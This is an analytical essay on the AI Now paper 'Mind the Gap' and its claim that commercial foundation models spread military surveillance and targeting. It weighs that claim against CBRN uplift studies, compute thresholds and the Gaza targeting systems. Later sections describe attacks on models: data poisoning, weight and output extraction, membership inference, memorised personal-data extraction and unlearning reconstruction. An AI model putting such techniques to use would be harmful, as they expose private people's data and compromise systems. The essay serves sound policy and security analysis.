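# "Mind the Gap": AI Now's argument that commercial foundation models spread military surveillance and targeting

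## What the paper argues and where it came from

Armed forces have begun to adopt AI models that companies first built for the commercial market. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that governments are guarding against the wrong danger. They say policymakers have focused on the chance that a chatbot might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and have neglected the use of the same models to help armies decide whom to watch and whom to attack. They say policymakers have also neglected the personal information in these models, which makes them useful for those decisions.

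"Mind the Gap" appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 18 October 2024. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research nonprofit, announced it four days later.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, trained in safety engineering, where engineers have to show that an aircraft or a reactor is fit to run before anyone relies on it. The institute credits her with safety audits of systems from drones to nuclear power plants, and with leading the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's coding model. She worked at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and co-founded AI Now. She spent more than a decade at Google, where staff protested against Project Maven, the company's drone work for the Pentagon. In the AI Now Institute's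 *The Great Google Revolt*, she calls the project's discovery "a watershed moment". Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI and has studied the origins of commercial surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Myers West*. The paper's demand for documentation of every component reflects standard practice in Khlaaf's field, and its focus on personal data continues a long-running criticism of the advertising business that reflects Whittaker's and West's backgrounds.

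### The terms

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on very large and varied data. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, names Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as the most prominent examples and says developers can customise such models for military work. Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Model weights are the numbers it has learned by the end of training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training at which a legal rule applies, such as the 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

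CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ISTAR stands for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which is the military work of finding, watching and selecting targets. The MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that surveys and strikes, is one ISTAR system in service. Personal data is information that can be used to identify or trace a person.

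### The argument

The case has six steps:

1. Governments have aimed their AI security policy at hypothetical CBRN uses.
2. The tools they chose, compute thresholds and limits on releasing model weights, do not reach ISTAR.
3. Commercial foundation models contain personal data, and personal data is useful for ISTAR.
4. Nobody has a reliable way to remove that data from a model or to protect it there.
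5. A military that builds on such a model also opens its own systems to attack.
6. It may therefore be necessary to keep military AI, and personal data, apart from commercial foundation models.

Much of this depends on Khlaaf and colleagues' view that what a system learns, rather than how it learns, sets AI apart. Researchers developed deep neural networks, the basis of today's foundation models, between the 1960s and the 1980s, and export rules already cover many of the chips and programs in a modern system. If they are right about what sets AI apart, a regulator who counts arithmetic operations is measuring the wrong thing. They add that compute tracks capability poorly, and that a small model built for one military task can beat a large general one while staying far below any compute threshold. They consider limits on releasing weights inadequate too, because attackers can recover training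 data from a model's answers alone.

Three months before *Mind the Gap*, Hickey (2024), writing from OpenAI, warned in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models make it cheap to turn civilian AI to military ends. Hickey's concern was that states would misread one another and escalate. *Mind the Gap* adds the issue of personal data.

Companies scrape such data from the web or buy it from brokers, and collect more to target advertisements and tune feeds. The authors point out that the same records are good intelligence. A model trained on them links commercial data to a target list. The authors also doubt that "machine unlearning", a family of methods for removing a record's influence from a trained model, solves the problem, since the update can itself expose the record.

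"Mind the Gap" cites three sales efforts as signs that militaries want foundation models for surveillance and targeting. Microsoft had proposed that the image generator DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. The contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from open sources, and Scale AI pitched an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. These are proposals and marketing. The paper first describes Primer's product as a "proposed" use, but some paragraphs later cites it as evidence that models "are being used" to write targeting reports. The sources it cites support only the weaker claim that this use was proposed.

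"Mind the Gap" also argues that commercial foundation models are vulnerable to attack, a claim that does not depend on its argument about personal data. In data poisoning, an adversary plants material on the web that ends up in a model's training data and changes how the model behaves. The people hired to label data or grade a model's answers could also do damage, through malice or carelessness. Safety-critical industries guard against such threats with traceability, a documented origin for every part of a system, including the data and labour that went into it. Commercial foundation models lack this documentation. "Mind the Gap" also cites the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who judged commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases".

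Khlaaf and colleagues stop short of calling outright for a military-exclusive model, one built for military use without commercial models or data as its base, though their argument seems to lead there. They write that such a model would still make mistakes and that an adversary who could observe its outputs might still extract its data, which is why the last step includes the word "may".

The paper's subtitle uses the phrase "covert proliferation". In arms control, proliferation is the spread of a weapon or the means to make one. Here, the surveillance and targeting capability can spread without smuggling because it is part of ordinary commercial products that arms controls do not treat as arms. For instance, a US executive order of February 2024 restricts transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to "countries of concern", but it does not cover a model trained on the same data.

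A case that fits part of the paper's argument surfaced within weeks. Fortune (2024) relayed a Reuters report that researchers linked to China's military had built ChatBIT, an intelligence-processing tool, on a year-old version of Meta's Llama without Meta's permission. That version was far from the state of the art, and it was unclear whether anyone was using the tool. ChatBIT fits less well with another part of the argument, since Meta had made it possible to build on Llama by releasing its weights.

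*Mind the Gap* synthesizes existing sources and reports no experiment of its own. Its 71 references include security research, journalism, government documents and company material. The authors describe their method as "claim-oriented", a term from safety engineering for testing a system against a specific claim that could turn out false. They apply it to other people's claims, chiefly that compute thresholds and weight controls work. They did not test whether a given foundation model holds personal data that would help a targeting officer.

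### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The authors cite as precedent three decision-support systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Such software recommends or ranks options, such as targets, while a person makes the formal decision. The authors cite no strike in which a foundation model chose the target.

Gospel produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures the military hits to shock the population. Lavender rates people, and Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people the military has already marked and alerts operators when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home.

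Much of the public detail on Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces the outlets' investigation. The officers said the military fed the system information on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software picked out features these people shared, looked for them across most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine and gives examples of incriminating features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

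Human Rights Watch says the technique is probably positive unlabeled learning. The software starts with a group of people who share a known label, here suspected militants, and searches a much larger group whose status is unknown for people who resemble them. The organisation argues that applying this to a whole population is largely guesswork.

Journalists and scholars often repeat the error rate of about 10 percent but seldom explain it. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and confirmed a Hamas affiliation for 90 percent. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

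The 10 percent figure is the share of marked people whom the system had marked wrongly, at the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. Officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets, and the share of errors presumably rose. The figure also depends on the army's own definition of an operative. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, so some people counted as correctly marked may have been civilians. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and the Lieber Institute at West Point likewise wrote that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. Given the lowered cut-offs and the training data, the true number could well be higher.

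The Israeli military disputes nearly all of this. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist, and described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the military also said its tools made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues instead that the tools served speed more than accuracy.

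Khlaaf and colleagues state twice that none of the three systems is a foundation model. They offer the systems as an analogy, in which personal data went into an error-prone prediction and people died as a result. The analogy supports the claim that personal data is valuable for targeting, but gives much less support to the claim that commercial models contain the right data. Whittaker told Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* that Ukraine could not build a system like Lavender because it has no fine-grained surveillance data on Russia's population. Israel had such data on Gaza because it had spent years collecting it. In the same article, Khlaaf pointed to WhatsApp metadata and Google Photos as a commercial ingredient, but WhatsApp and Google Photos are services that hold people's data, not models trained on it.

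### The five proposals

The paper ends with five considerations for policymakers:

1. Treat personal data in the training data of foundation models as a national security risk, perhaps by building on existing data-protection rules.
2. Require traceability for every military AI system.
3. Find out whether military-exclusive foundation models are feasible without commercial sources, and whether they would be more accurate and protect intelligence better.
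4. Restrict flows of citizens' personal data that adversaries could use to target them, and extend the restrictions to models trained on that data.
5. Protect human rights where governments use foundation models for national security, for instance by limiting the transfer of data to intelligence agencies that would otherwise need a warrant for it.

### Reception

Both the institute's announcement and press coverage stated the paper's claims more strongly than the paper did. The AI Now Institute's announcement, *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* (2024), reported that plans were under way to put foundation models into the Israeli systems, which the paper does not assert. It also changed "may be necessary" in the paper's conclusion to "will be necessary". Defense One interviewed all three authors and gave a fair account of their worries about data and poisoning, but it described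 Lavender and Where's Daddy as foundation models, which would have led readers to think that what the authors feared had already happened.

In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, defended the decision as good for global security and American leadership. TechCrunch cited "Mind the Gap" in its coverage, and the AI Now Institute reproduces the passage in *Meta says it’s making its Llama models available for US national security* (2024). The passage presents the paper's assessment of military-exclusive models as a recommendation to create them.

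*Mind the Gap* was taken up most fully at the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco that same month. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), cite the paper repeatedly. They fault existing lists of AI harms for leaving out military uses, repeat the concern about personal data and ISTAR, and endorse traceability. They also keep the distinction that Defense One lost. The co-authors include staff of Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, which makes the endorsement more interesting than one from the institute's usual allies. But Khlaaf is also a co-author, and some of the wording closely follows the earlier paper, so the proceedings are hardly independent confirmation. They list the concern among the gaps in existing work and deal mostly with tools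 for developers.

The AI Now Institute's *AI admin tools pose a threat to national security* later extended the argument to coding, IT tickets and other office work inside the US military, arguing that even banal uses can introduce risks. Khlaaf has also kept the same ranking of dangers. She told Nature in September 2026 that unreliable AI in life-or-death settings worried her far more than human extinction, according to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*.

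As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of *Mind the Gap*. Opposing arguments come from people debating the same questions, many of whom think that CBRN deserves the attention it gets or that armed forces are better off with commercial models than without them.

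## Whether a focus on weapons of mass destruction misses military targeting

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³. Khlaaf and colleagues trace this rule to concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Officials feared that a capable enough model would make these weapons easier to design or acquire, and they used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of capability. Almost no model had passed 10²⁶ when *Mind the Gap* appeared, so the rule didn't cover the models that armed forces were trying out.

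"Mind the Gap" is right that the order's reporting threshold was a poor guide to military use, but lowering it would not have helped much. The order required developers to report on their training runs and how they protected their weights, but not on what customers did with a model. An army could therefore have picked targets with a reported model as freely as with an unreported one.

### What became of the thresholds

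President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), who had written most of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* by then, describe compute as the common first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. Gupta and Reddie (2026) recount a similar reversal in export rules in *The LLM Mirage*. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended controls from advanced chips to the weights of trained models. Within four months it announced it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

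Compute thresholds survive elsewhere, including in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes help with CBRN weapons but excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Military targeting therefore now escapes these laws mainly because legislators have explicitly excluded much of it, rather than because of compute thresholds.

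Some models have also passed the old American threshold. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count of models above the threshold depends on outside estimates.

### Small models and old safety standards

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, take much the same view of thresholds without relying on personal data. They call the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power that went into it a "mirage". They point to Ukraine, whose forces are deploying models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia Jetson Orin boards, which are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components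 on American and allied destroyers.

Both examples count against compute thresholds. They also count against another part of *Mind the Gap*, because neither involves a commercial foundation model or anyone's personal data. An army that lost access to every commercial chatbot could still build a drone that recognises a tank. Khlaaf and colleagues partly support this objection by arguing that narrow models often do better at military tasks. They answer that AI companies are already adapting general models with military data, which makes foundation models one of several routes to military AI.

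Gupta and Reddie would define weaponization by intent and demonstrated capability. Independent evaluators would test, for example, whether a system can propose a workable route to a nerve agent or recognise targets through degraded sensors, and regulators would use the results to set thresholds. They still list CBRN as a danger, along with cyberattacks and military functions, but object to how such dangers are measured.

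In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk has helped AI companies lower the standards that defence systems have long had to meet. They cite as a model the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr wanted engineers to measure risks and democratic institutions to decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

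In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies apply the term to much looser exercises, such as showing that a model will not cause a "catastrophe", without defining that word. The strictest level in the engineering standard they cite allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. None of the AI company frameworks they discuss sets a comparable limit. They also criticise Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's generative AI study group, for evaluating general capabilities, and object to its replacement by a unit meant for rapid experimentation.

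Khlaaf and West make a good case that the vocabulary has changed. Their causal claim is weaker, because they identify no weapons programme in which existential risk led an official to waive a test. They quote Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", but he sounds more impatient with people who warn of catastrophe than in agreement with them. Khlaaf and West reply that the warnings made "safety" sound speculative and therefore easy to dismiss. That may be so, but commercial pressure and rivalry with China could have produced the same result without the warnings.

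### The case for putting CBRN first

People who give CBRN weapons priority do so because of the size of the possible harm. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* warns that a country, a group or even one person could use "AI-created weapons of mass destruction to cause a global catastrophe". Nobody can recall a contagious virus after its release, whereas an army can suspend a faulty targeting system to limit further deaths, though this does nothing for the people it has already killed.

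Their second argument is that few organisations can run a national surveillance and bombing campaign, whereas a biological attack might need only a small group with enough knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, conclude that "the pool of people is growing who could access enough rare knowledge" to attempt biological misuse. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, describe how the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande briefed White House officials in 2023. He brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, properly assembled, could start a pandemic, and said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

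Another argument for focusing on weapons of mass destruction is that states choosing military targets are already subject to legal limits and reviews that a terrorist with a virus would ignore. The law of armed conflict requires states to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. As Gupta and Reddie explain, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. American export law covers weapons and surveillance equipment, and Khlaaf and colleagues accept that it may already cover some military training data.

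This is the weakest of the three arguments. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) finds that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI. General duties also did little to stop the 20-second target checks that Israeli officers described. The arguments from scale and from the number of possible attackers are much harder to answer, if models do help.

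Hersman and Nelson agree with *Mind the Gap* that the dominant CBRN scenario is too narrow, but they would widen it to include other weapons. They think the CBRN agenda is too preoccupied with a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pays too little attention to states, organised terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives.

### How much do models help with biological weapons?

Khlaaf and colleagues call the CBRN danger "hypothetical" and cite a RAND article on AI in biological attacks. In RAND's experiment, 15 teams planned attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. "Hypothetical" was a fair description of the public evidence in October 2024.

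The most demanding test since then was a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Only 5.2 percent of the group with models finished the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 percent of the others, which is no meaningful difference. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and tended to get further through each procedure. A later pooled estimate put the benefit of the models at about 1.4 times, with a range from a modest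 handicap to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Many readers took this as evidence for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by working in a lab. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and found another cause. One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate in the lab may have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The null result is therefore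 a poor guide to current systems, though the reanalysis does not show that a newer model would have helped.

AI models already greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based biology work. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours on problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew which condition they were in. Still, nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

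Amazon's trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear scenario, to plan how to smuggle material. Some participants used an unreleased model and others used a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. Only the radiological plans met the study's strict threshold for material improvement, and the biological plans improved least. To meet the threshold, the model had to improve both plans written from scratch and plans that people had already drafted. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, then confirmed that the new version fell below the threshold before releasing it more widely.

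Other developers have acted on weaker evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared its Beam model with an existing rival, Kimi K3, as one input to the company's risk assessment before release. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The trial had no laboratory stage, and its results were not statistically significant.

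Most of these studies focus on novices, who may be the wrong people to worry about. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

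People have also been trying to use AI for biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of researchers using its models for biology that could have aided weapons development. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Such research also has legitimate uses, so the cases do not establish that all five were weapons projects. An AI-assisted biological attack remains hypothetical, but substantial AI help with the planning and computer work is already real, so calling the whole field hypothetical is misleading.

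*Mind the Gap* compared CBRN and ISTAR uses unevenly. It set possible CBRN uses of foundation models against "present" military uses of AI, but its evidence that militaries used foundation models consisted of sales proposals. A fair comparison in October 2024 would have treated both uses of foundation models as possible dangers.

### What larger models can do

Khlaaf and colleagues call the idea that more compute brings unforeseen capabilities an "unproven hypothesis". They also say that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike those in their training data.

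The second claim no longer holds. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies it as correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate computer checks that confirmed the result. No training set contained a proof, because nobody had one. A defender of the claim could say that the proof recombines familiar mathematics and so stays within the distribution, but then the claim would rule out very little that a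 weapons designer or an intelligence officer might want from a model.

The claim about compute is more convincing. A famous proof does not show how much of the achievement came from scale rather than better training methods or a skilled human partner. It also does not show that any particular danger begins at 10²⁶ operations.

Targeting decisions are also harder to check than mathematical proofs. A proof checker rejects a faulty step, but no equivalent program can confirm that the man in a house is a militant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A system can perform well on average and still fail in ways its operator cannot see, so the mathematical results do little to answer the concern about reliability in "Mind the Gap".

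The results in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) make the concern about capability in "Mind the Gap" more pressing. The tests included using fragmentary information to locate people. On some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained experts could do before. Khlaaf and colleagues underrated foundation models in a passage meant to warn about them. If the models were as limited as that passage suggests, an adversary would have less reason to want one for surveillance.

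### Whether controlling weights is futile

*Mind the Gap* calls debate over releasing weights "futile", partly on the grounds that attackers can extract a model's parameters through ordinary queries. It cites *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. That layer turns a model's internal calculations into scores for possible next words. The attack also revealed the width of the models' internal representations, but it did not recover the other layers, which the attackers would have needed to run the models.

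A footnote in *Mind the Gap* defines "model extraction" differently, as training a new model on an existing model's outputs to imitate it. This is a more serious threat to weight controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller models whose reasoning it had greatly improved by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. DeepSeek had full access to the model it was copying, and it started with capable models that other companies had released. An outsider needs a similar starting model, computing power and many queries, and the resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. Keeping weights secret therefore still gives some advantage, though copying reduces it.

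Keeping weights also lets a company watch how people use its model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted on its own service. In one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A CNN report carried by KEYT describes a user with suspected links to China's military who sought help with surveillance from the Chinese model Kimi, unaware that the queries were going to Claude. Because Anthropic hosts Claude, it could detect both and intervene, though only after they had gained access. Meta could not do this with ChatBIT, whose developers had Llama's weights on their own machines.

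### Whether attention to CBRN crowds out ISTAR

The claim that policymakers neglect ISTAR has better support than the claim that a focus on CBRN caused the neglect. Raman and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* when they warn against too narrow a focus, and they widened their own list of risks between drafts. The final list has eight categories, including CBRN, cyberattacks, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, but none for military surveillance and targeting. If sympathetic readers of the paper left this category out, it was probably missing from many other lists.

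Showing that the focus on CBRN displaced work on military AI would require evidence that money, staff or legislative time moved from one to the other, or that officials turned down work on targeting because CBRN came first. Khlaaf and colleagues offer no such evidence. Governments were also working on military AI at the time, largely through other channels. The Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, with a framework that directed agencies to identify and prohibit unacceptable uses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe talks on autonomous weapons, at the United Nations and elsewhere, that produced few useful standards. They blame disputes over definitions, fear of losing an advantage to rivals and a shortage of technical expertise, none of which depends on a focus on CBRN.

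The revocation of Executive Order 14110 provides a rough test of whether concern about CBRN weapons crowded out attention to ISTAR. If it did, attention to ISTAR should have grown after the revocation. By Gupta and Reddie's account, the American debate over AI controls turned instead to industrial competitiveness and chip sales. This is only one episode, and a change of president makes it hard to interpret, but concern about CBRN weapons does not seem to have been crowding out ISTAR.

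Anthropic's tests of intelligence targeting also count against the claim that a focus on weapons of mass destruction misses military targeting. The tests came from the company's Frontier Red Team, which had published *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) a year earlier, so a group that studied the risk of biological weapons went on to study targeting as well. But it did so nearly two years after *Mind the Gap*, and it was concerned with people who misuse Claude. Khlaaf and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different problem, armed forces that use a model with its maker's consent.

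## Whether personal data in commercial models can serve surveillance and targeting

The most distinctive claim in *Mind the Gap* is that personal data makes a commercial model "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists". The paper does not distinguish between three ways this could happen. A model might repeat personal details it memorised in training. It might work out who someone is from text that a user supplies. Or an army might load its own intercepts and location records into a model and ask questions about them. Only memorisation requires the target's data to have been in the training set.

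An invented example helps distinguish these. Jana Novak does the accounts for a small haulage firm that carries supplies to an army base. The firm's website gives her work email, an old classified ad gives her phone number, and she complains about work on a drivers' forum under a pseudonym. A hostile intelligence service wants to know who she is, where she is and whether she matters to the supply line.

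### What models memorise about people

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker usually checks whether the model predicts the record unusually well, because training improves a model's predictions on its training data. Training-data extraction recovers the records themselves.

*Mind the Gap* uses these terms loosely. It treats "model inversion" as another name for training-data extraction, but *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), a study it relies on, separates the two. Inversion produces a representative example of a category, while extraction recovers an actual training example. *Mind the Gap* also lists membership inference as a way to extract data, although membership inference only indicates whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set. If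 the hostile service had one of Novak's forum posts, it could learn at most that the post was probably in the training set.

Even that would be hard with a language model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The attack scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

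Extraction is the more serious threat. Nasr and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They chose the 350,000 images that recurred most often in its training data, because the model was most likely to have memorised these, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. The model normally produces a different picture each time, so a cluster of near-identical pictures suggested a memorised original. From 175 million pictures they recovered 94 training images by a strict measure of similarity, and 109 when they included near-copies found by eye, or about three images for every 10,000 captions.

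They had more success with Imagen, a larger model from Google, recovering 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. They also recovered three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, so a photo's rarity does not guarantee privacy. Still, most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had appeared at least 100 times in its training data, which is more likely for a politician's portrait than for a bookkeeper's staff photo.

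Language models memorise personal details too. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from web text. A model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly when given the words just before each one, and the smallest model tested reproduced 2.7 percent. This is a real leak, but an attacker who has the words before Novak's phone number probably already has the classified ad that contains it.

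An attacker can also extract email addresses without any such text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes sending the model GPT-J-6B only a blank email header, 5,000 times. On average the replies contained 374 real addresses from its training data, which included the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. But the attacker can't choose whose address the model reveals, and has to check each one because models also invent plausible addresses.

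Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, found that translating the surrounding text doesn't reliably stop a model from leaking memorized personal data. They took English web pages containing emails, phone numbers and Twitter handles, translated the text before each detail into four other languages, and still recovered some of the details. They recovered far fewer when they paraphrased the text, even in English. A foreign intelligence service could work in its own language, but it would still need something close to the original wording.

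Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of what looks like memory is guesswork. Across 32 languages, their largest model completed about 1 percent of email addresses and 0.2 percent of phone numbers from the preceding text. In most of the successful cases, the prompt already contained something close to the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Prompts built around a person's name, which a spy looking for Novak's number would have to use, produced the right phone number less than 0.01 percent of the time.

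Luo and colleagues tested models of at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models memorise more, so the rates may be higher for the leading commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that memorised text can be extracted from commercial models too, at least for famous books, though most attempts recovered little. A private person's phone number is much harder to extract than text from a bestseller, so a search for Novak's would most likely return a wrong number or none. Even a correct number might be years out of date, and it would provide neither her location nor a reason to put her on a target list.

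### Whether a model can forget someone

The warning in *Mind the Gap* that unlearning can expose a record rests on Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, who compared a model before and after the deletion of one record. For linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, they derive

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

Here β⁺ and β⁻ are the model's weights before and after the deletion, x is the deleted record, α is a scaling factor, and C describes how the features vary together. An attacker can estimate C from public data of the same kind. Multiplying C by the change in the weights gives a scaled copy of the deleted record. One feature always equals 1, so the attacker can use it to correct the scale. The attack works even when the owner deletes the record properly and retrains from scratch.

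That study's result applies poorly to large language models. Its subtitle is "Simple Models are Vulnerable", a qualification that *Mind the Gap* leaves out. One of the models had about 40,000 parameters, while a large language model has billions. The attacker also needs the model's weights from both before and after a person's record is deleted. A company that hosts its model doesn't release the weights, and successive releases of an open model differ by far more than one person's record.

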